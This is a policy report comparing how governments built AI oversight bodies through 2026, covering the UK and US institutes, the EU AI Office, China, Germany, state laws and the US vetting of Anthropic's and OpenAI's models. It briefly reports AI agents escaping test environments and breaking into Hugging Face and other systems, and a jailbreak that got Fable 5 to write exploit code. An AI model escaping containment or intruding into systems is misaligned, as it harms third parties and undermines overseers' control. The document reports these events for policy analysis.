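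Italy acted first because its data protection authority could use the EU's general law on personal data, which had applied since 2018, and did not need a new one. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. However, the authority could act only on privacy, not on the risk that a model might help someone build a weapon.

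China also built on earlier rules. Its regulations on synthetic media took effect on January 10, 2023, 41 days after ChatGPT's release, and already covered software that generates text or answers questions in a conversation. China's lag was therefore arguably 41 days, not 258. The April draft would have made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data and given them three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content. After public comment, the final version relaxed these demands and exempted research and any service not offered to the public in China.

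Biden's order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to report on the training of very large models and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Measuring only how long a government took to issue its first rule would miss a reversal like this.

The EU's 373 days ended in a political agreement, and the act did not enter into force until August 1, 2024. Its provisions apply in stages, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Safer and more transparent AI*. The rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which the Commission had planned from the start, have been delayed the most. An amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing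 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. These rules were the core of the 2021 proposal and will have taken more than six and a half years to apply. The chapter that legislators added in a hurry after ChatGPT's release took effect before them.

### Whether public attention causes rules

ChatGPT's release seems to have led to much more AI regulation. One researcher compiled a list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, which averaged 0.15 a month before the release and 1.00 a month after it. Those rates imply about 14 events in the eight years before and 37 in the three years after. One person decided what counted as an event, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

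To look for the cause, the researcher compared these events with a database of world news and online search data. Rules came fastest when news coverage of AI was most enthusiastic. Search interest predicted favourable coverage, but not the other way around, so journalists may have been following the public. Once the analysis accounted for search interest, the volume of coverage did not improve predictions of rules.

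The tests could not show that public attention causes regulation. Attention, news coverage, new models and new laws all rose together after 2022, and with so few events it is hard to separate their effects. Still, the timing counts somewhat against the theory that regulation needs a disaster, since nobody had died in an AI catastrophe by 2023. ChatGPT drew legislators' attention to AI roughly as a boiler explosion drew it to steamboats, but it left them without a clear account of what had gone wrong.

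### Britain's institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release. It was the first publicly backed institute of its kind in the world, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has no statute of its own. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or evading human control, and look for ways around the models' safeguards.

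Ministers can easily change a body they created by ministerial decision. In February 2025 the technology secretary renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a release from DSIT, the science department that then housed it. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The move brought it closer to the centre of power but gave it no new authority over companies.

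The institute sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them. In September 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long such an arrangement will last.

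In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, nearly two years of its usual funding, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, go rogue.

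Legal powers have come much more slowly than money. Britain still has no comprehensive AI law, and ministers have not produced the bill they had led people to expect, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The backbench MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines by its capacity to seriously damage British security, but such bills rarely pass without government support. When Narayan announced plans for stronger protections, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out that they included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligations for developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Polo as adding that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack.

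### The American institute and its successor

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same week as the British one and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* notes that officials described dropping the word "safety" as a shift towards innovation and standards. By November 2026 the institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

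CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians alter or suppress findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

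The centre's staff are widely respected, but nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to them, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre has less than a third of the British institute's staff. When OpenAI and Anthropic published safety reports on several leading models in 2026, they credited the British testers with finding multiple weaknesses and the American testers with none. This is a crude measure, since the centre may have reported problems privately, but it suggests that budget is not the only difference between the two institutes.

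A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would write the centre into law, with $20 million a year. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet tell what it would require. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously. Judging by Lewis's figures, a statute would make the centre somewhat more likely to last. A centre that lasts may still have little influence, however, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted it to concentrate on technical standards.

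### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision of January 24, 2024 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). The office is part of the Commission and gets its main powers from the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to use the office to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, get access to the models, and order companies to reduce a risk. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

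An inquiry normally starts with a request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the reply is not good enough, the office can evaluate the model itself. The office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

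An early test of these powers came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported similar incidents. By early November the office had asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed the reports the act requires but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

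The European Commission was considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that might open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The AI Act exempts some research, so the case might depend on whether the companies had properly assessed the risks of their internal testing. The AI Office took about three months to ask detailed questions about the break-ins, much longer than the American response to the flash crash, though it had gained its powers only days after the first disclosure.

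The office is also small for its task. It has 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and campaign group, told Soares that the office should therefore focus on the few companies with the most capable models. Britain's institute, which cannot compel anyone, has more than twice as many technical staff as the EU has people working on AI safety.

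Meanwhile, the office's responsibilities are growing. Since July 27, 2026, it has had sole charge of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. These systems include most of the best-known chatbots. The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies.

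Of the bodies described here, the AI Office is the closest to a dedicated AI regulator, but it is not an independent safety regulator in this report's sense. It belongs to the Commission, which also promotes AI in Europe, and its new scientific adviser is supposed to help with adoption as well as testing. The Commission's wider interests could also affect enforcement. When it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price. A fine over AI would probably also be against an American company.

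### China's cyberspace regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China dates from 2011 and took its present form in 2014. It is also an office of the Communist Party, and it supervises all of China's internet, not just AI. It has still exercised more power over AI products than any of the Western bodies.

Under China's 2023 rules, a company must assess the security of a generative AI service and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document sets out how to run the assessment. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought not to answer. Officials also test the models themselves, and companies wait for registration before they launch. Although this is officially called filing, it works much like licensing. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered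 302 services by the end of 2024.

China's rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and many of the tests concern politically forbidden material. China's quick response is therefore mainly evidence that a state can move fast when a technology threatens its control of information. The rules also cover discrimination, privacy and accuracy, but in 2023 they included little on loss of control over AI or help with biological weapons. Regulators could add tests for these dangers, because companies already submit their models before launch. But the rules apply only to services for the public, so a company could develop a dangerous model for its own use without registering it.

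### Germany's new institute

Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026 to found an AI Safety and Security Institute. The government announced the decision on August 31, more than two years after Germany endorsed an international statement in Seoul that encouraged such institutes. Wählisch (2026) explains in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the decision drew more public attention because Germans were debating whether criminals might use Anthropic's Claude Mythos to attack the country's financial system.

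Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute is so far a small team in Berlin that draws on two existing authorities, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. It has no permanent legal form, and proposals for its budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, suggest making it a company wholly owned by the state, like Germany's agency for disruptive innovation. A special law lets that agency pay more than the civil service and carry over 30 per cent of its federal money to the next year. These freedoms would matter to an institute that has to compete with AI companies for staff and change its research plans within months.

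The government has said that the institute will not regulate anyone. Pralle and colleagues think that housing it temporarily in the Federal Network Agency could still cause trouble, because the agency helps enforce the AI Act in Germany. A developer that showed the institute an unreleased model might worry that the agency would use what it learned to ask the Commission for an investigation. They therefore recommend that the institute share only general findings with its parent authorities. This would protect its access to models, but a German official who found a serious danger in one company's model might have no clear way to pass the evidence to someone who could act on it.

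### California, New York and Illinois

American states have passed binding rules without building laboratories. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, the day after the researcher's observation period ended. If a state law counts, the American lag after ChatGPT's release was 37 months, only five more than the EU's. Most of the law's duties apply to developers that have trained a very large model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

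California uses existing agencies to administer its AI rules. Companies send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The state adopted its rules a year later, after dropping the board and the earlier bill's stricter requirements.

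New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same revenue threshold. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also provides for an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers can already register. The legislature had voted for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the governor negotiated the maximum down to $1 million. That is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the threshold and much less for the largest developers, while the EU's maximum is at least 3 per cent.

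Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state had required. Auditors could check whether a company follows its published plan, which can't be determined from the plan itself or from incident reports. How useful the audits are will depend much on whether the auditors are more independent than the steamboat inspectors of 1838 were.

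### Whether testing institutes come before regulators

The main bodies differ most in their power to compel. The table lists a budget or staff figure only where one exists for AI work.

| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Staff | Yearly budget | Power to compel companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Government decision | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million | None |
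| US CAISSI | November 2023 | Commerce Department decision | Under a third of the UK institute's | $10 million | None |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Commission decision and AI Act | 145 | Part of the Commission's | Documents, model access, corrective orders and fines |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 2011 | State Council decision and internet laws | No AI figure | No AI figure | Registration before launch, suspension and fines |
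| Germany's institute | June 2026 | National Security Council decision | Team from two authorities | Undecided | None |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Before AI; AI role since January 2026 | SB 53 | No AI figure | No AI figure | Receives mandatory reports; attorney general seeks fines |
| New York's AI office | Law in force from January 2027 | RAISE Act | No figure yet | No figure yet | Mandatory reports and fines |

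Britain and the United States announced their AI testing institutes within days of each other, around an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Three years and a series of alarming incidents later, neither has created a national regulator for advanced AI. People often suppose that governments build testing institutes first and regulators later. Both countries did start with institutes, but they are hardly independent cases because they acted around the same summit, and it is still only a prediction that regulators will follow.

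EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act nearly seven weeks before the Commission founded the AI Office, so it was clear from the start that the office would enforce the law. The office then spent 30 months hiring staff and preparing guidance before it could fine anyone. China regulated generative AI in 2023 through an existing agency, and a group of Chinese research bodies formed a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes only in February 2025. Germany was already subject to the AI Act when it founded its institute. The American states began with reporting duties and fines.

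Governments that have no AI law and want to act quickly seem to start by founding an institute. Ministers can open one without a vote, and it threatens nobody's profits, so the organised opponents Wilson describes have little reason to fight it. Developers may even welcome it, as OpenAI did when it asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. At least 11 countries founded such institutes in under two years. In the American record, every older technology except the government's own atomic project took much longer to get a regulator.

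An institute that relies on voluntary access may find it hard to become a regulator. Companies show it their secrets partly because it cannot punish them, and they might show it less if it could. A law can make access compulsory, as the AI Act does, but the government then has to overcome the political opposition it avoided by setting up an institute.

Britain may be the first to face this choice. In the autumn of 2026 Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Birt wanted the same bill to create a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend regulating new sectors as threats emerged. The government rejected a single regulator, though it had proposed 64 amendments of its own. Some of these would give ministers more power over the technology that companies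 may buy.

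## How the United States came to vet AI models in 2026

While Britain's Parliament considered whether to give the AI Security Institute legal powers, the American government was already influencing when companies released their most capable models. Congress had passed no law to do this, so officials relied on an executive order, a power over exports and private requests. They worried mainly about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model whose exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders.

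### The June order

President Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal Biden's AI order. His own order, which set up a voluntary government review of AI models, nearly failed. In May the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, and others in the industry. Lawfare reports that some objectors feared the voluntary review could become de facto licensing. On June 2, twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

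Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA is an intelligence agency that also protects military and other secret government networks. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners are meant to use their early access to strengthen the defences of important systems such as power grids and banks.

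Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although many news reports described the period as a review before public release. It adds that the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner. In principle, a developer and the government could agree to keep a model among the partners indefinitely.

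Trump was using the president's general authority to direct federal agencies. He invoked no statute that would let him compel AI companies, so the scheme had to be voluntary. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Under another, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not rely on it to sue officials who took longer than 30 days.

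### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that used it for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had spent the previous weeks testing Fable's safeguards with American officials, the British institute and private specialists.

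At 5.21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and were using export law to take the model off the market entirely.

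The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that many less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat in reply.

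The two sides also gave different accounts of what happened before the controls. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an anonymous White House official who called them "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. If that was the real reason, no improvement to Fable's safeguards would have been enough to get the controls lifted.

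The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The original emergency order had concerned two products, but the continuing arrangement that followed covered models Anthropic had not yet built. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances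 changed.

### The legal basis for the withdrawal

The Commerce Department usually publishes lists of the goods and technologies that need an export licence. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can also use an "is informed" letter to privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

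This law is a poor fit for a chatbot that people use over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the main regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from a fixed list of countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered foreigners from every country and identified no military use.

It is also unclear whether using Fable counts as an export. American law can treat the transfer of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology itself is released. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained system. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

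The department might reply that a rival could collect huge numbers of Fable's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. According to the Harvard essay, this argument probably would not persuade a court. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the department does not treat giving a foreigner that version as an export of this kind. A Biden administration rule would have added model weights to the list of controlled items and might have provided a firmer basis, but Trump's officials rescinded it in May 2025.

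A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have spared it a ruling on whether it had the power to impose them.

On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests the department had run, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and who would decide when Fable could return. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for controls on emerging technologies.

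Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had done no review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own risk assessment, and that the Commerce Department's testing centre did such assessments. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's procedure, which was still voluntary.

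### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a preview for about 20 companies. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved those companies, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the list of participants with officials. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after Anthropic's models had become unavailable, so the government did not need to use any legal power.

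In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the public and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI said it had agreed to the process as a short-term step towards a wider release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval.

The June order had given officials 60 days to design a regular procedure. They finished it by the deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and on August 4 they presented it to selected companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The administration did not publish the final version, and attendees could not scan or photograph it, so even those companies have had to work largely from memory. It was still unpublished in mid-October,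 when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the procedure covered.

People briefed on the framework described some of its contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. That last requirement could hinder developers, because AI companies use their newest models in their own research. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge.

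The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This pleased people who want American open models to compete with Chinese ones, but it is an odd choice for safety, because a check before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the model afterward.

Smaller companies complained that they could not prepare for rules they had not seen. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that companies left out of the briefing would know too little about the review to volunteer for it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) adds that much of the industry did not know who the trusted partners would be. A secret voluntary scheme may therefore miss the newcomers that officials know least about.

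### Whether this is licensing

Several analysts with different politics have called the result de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order was a preapproval system from the start, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did. The government decided which standards a model had to meet, who got early access and when the public could use it.

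The administration rejects the label, citing the clause in the June order that disclaims licensing, and calls the framework voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". By the administration's account, the government worked with willing companies and used export law once, against a particular danger.

The critics' case is stronger for June and July. The Commerce Department imposed a formal licence requirement on two models, though only for foreigners, and OpenAI then waited for official consent that no law required. The evidence for a permanent system is weaker. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the government has asked for changes to later models or simply tested them. The reported request to keep new models from British testers suggests that the government had still not given up control by September.

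This arrangement also lacks much of what makes an ordinary licence useful to its holder. An applicant for a pilot's licence knows the requirements, receives a decision and can rely on it afterwards. China publishes instructions for the tests it requires of chatbots, but an American developer has no published test to pass, and approval would not protect it from a letter like the one Anthropic received.

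### Speed, secrecy and favour

The strongest point in the administration's favour is its speed. It issued a binding order three days after Fable's release and about two months after Mythos was announced. Italy's data protection authority took 120 days to act against ChatGPT. A new American statute would have taken far longer, and officials who believed criminals could soon use Fable to attack hospitals or banks would have had good reason not to wait.

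The system is also flexible. The Commerce Department could let selected organisations use Mythos 5 while keeping the other restrictions. The NSA can raise or lower its threshold as models improve, without asking Congress to amend a definition. Some secrecy is reasonable too, since a company that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

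The Atlantic Council would let some technical details of the tests stay classified but wants the government to publish the criteria for restricting a model, the notice a company will get and the way to appeal. If the reasons for a decision are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it was made carefully or hastily. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that officials had hired too few experts and had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

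They also cannot tell whether the government is treating companies equally. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it acted against Fable. Anthropic had insisted on limits to the military use of its models, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Transformer found it hard to say whether officials wanted to prevent harm or to crush a company they disliked. The treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against a vendetta. It suggests that officials wanted control over any model that capable and punished the company that had refused to pause. But officials never had to show that they had applied the same standard to both companies.

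The White House could also show favouritism in choosing who gets early access. The Center for American Progress imagines it secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it is a risk because the category of trusted partner is undefined and the models are useful for almost everything. Just Security adds that the largest AI companies may like the arrangement because they help write its rules and get a government endorsement that smaller rivals lack.

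Like Biden's reporting rules, the system rests on executive decisions, so a president could end it in a day, and officials could tighten it just as quickly. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company can plan around a strict law more easily than around decisions that officials can change at any time.

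### The September turn

Between July and September, several developers disclosed that AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems, usually during tests. The best-known case was the break-in at Hugging Face. The incidents exposed a gap in the new framework, which Axios reported in September had no process for companies to report publicly on harm caused by unreleased models. Officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which is too late for a review to prevent an accident during the developer's own testing.

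The incidents strengthened the case for binding rules, which some in the industry already supported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written on June 10 that it was time to go beyond transparency laws to "more serious and binding regulation of AI". Two days later the government withdrew his company's models. He published another essay on September 12, as public concern about the incidents grew. Trump dismissed the danger and chose an agreement with the companies over regulation.

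On September 29 he and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump described the approach as self-policing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out the four layers of checks that each company promised to adopt:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and that stop models from hacking or getting into systems they should not reach.
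2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The first layer addresses the summer's incidents more directly than the June framework does, because it applies during training. The structure resembles the auditing of public companies' accounts, where outside auditors report to a committee of directors. But public companies must follow published accounting standards, and in the United States a federal board inspects their auditors. None of the Accord's four layers is a government body, and auditors of AI controls have few agreed standards to apply.

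The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this might raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. A statute could protect companies from such suits when they cooperate on safety, but a voluntary agreement generally cannot. The Accord suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

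The deadlines for the auditors and the board committees fell on December 3. They were the first test of the Accord that outsiders could check by date, but the agreement sets no penalty for missing them. A company that lied to customers about its audits might face a case under ordinary consumer protection law, while one that openly abandoned the promise would mostly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which may be the more persuasive of the two after June.

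### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, as far as the law allowed. The change did not mean officials thought any system had surpassed the best human minds. The order also called for draft legislation within 60 days to define the term, and a legal definition could affect which products later rules cover.

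On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the civil service

They are to consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others, and to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by February 1, 2027. The Force has no disclosed budget and no regulatory power of its own. Ferguson's commission could already sue companies for deceptive or unfair practices. None of the four runs the bureau that sent the letter to Anthropic or the centre that tests models for the Commerce Department.

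Despite its name, the Force is an ordinary task force. Its stated purpose is to ensure that America continues to lead the world in the technology, so it would not be an independent safety regulator even if it acquired binding powers. It fits the pattern Howell and Lewis found, in which presidents create bodies they can direct and dismiss. Its report could recommend something more lasting, but its leaders would then be advising Trump to accept limits on a power he now exercises freely.

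### The parts of a regulator that now exist

By early December 2026, the federal government could perform several of a regulator's functions, but it had divided them among bodies with other purposes.

| Function | Federal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| See models before release | Yes, for closed models whose developers take part |
| Test them | Yes, through the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre |
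| Stop or restrict a model | Yes in practice, through export law, on doubtful legal grounds |
| Publish safety standards | No; the NSA's threshold and the review framework are secret |
| Require reports of incidents | No general duty; California has one |
| Inspect developers | No; the Accord relies on private auditors |
| Fine a developer for poor safety | No penalty written for this purpose |
| Hear appeals | No special procedure |
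| Separate safety from promotion | No |

The most striking entry is the American government's power to stop a model. Britain's institute lacks this power, and a few months earlier most observers would have said the American government lacked it too. The power rests on export law, so it depends on foreigners using the product. It would do little to stop a company from using a dangerous model only inside its own American laboratories, with American staff. A takeoff might begin in such a laboratory, since a developer could use its best model to build the next one before selling either.

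The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluates AI models but has no power to restrict them. That power belongs to the export bureau, which mainly does other work. The Atlantic Council proposes that the bureau act only on a written finding from the centre, and that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence. Both changes would make hasty action harder while still allowing the government to act quickly.

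The United States therefore vets AI models without a dedicated regulator. Companies have seen what can happen when one refuses, which makes the arrangement stronger than a testing institute alone. It is still weaker than a licensing agency, because officials don't have to review the next model.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. They will not need Trump's agreement to hold hearings, demand documents or question officials under oath, so the secret framework may soon become public. Congress also sets the export bureau's budget. The bureau has asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and legislators could attach conditions about how it treats AI models.

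There is already a dispute over whether to create a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to one subject, for AI. AI touches the work of many existing committees, and a single panel could build up expertise and follow the subject as a whole. But established committees rarely like to give up jurisdiction. After Democrats won the House in 2018, they had a similar argument about climate change, and the select committee they set up could neither advance bills nor issue its own subpoenas. An AI committee with the same limits could publicise the problem, but the existing committees would still draft any law.

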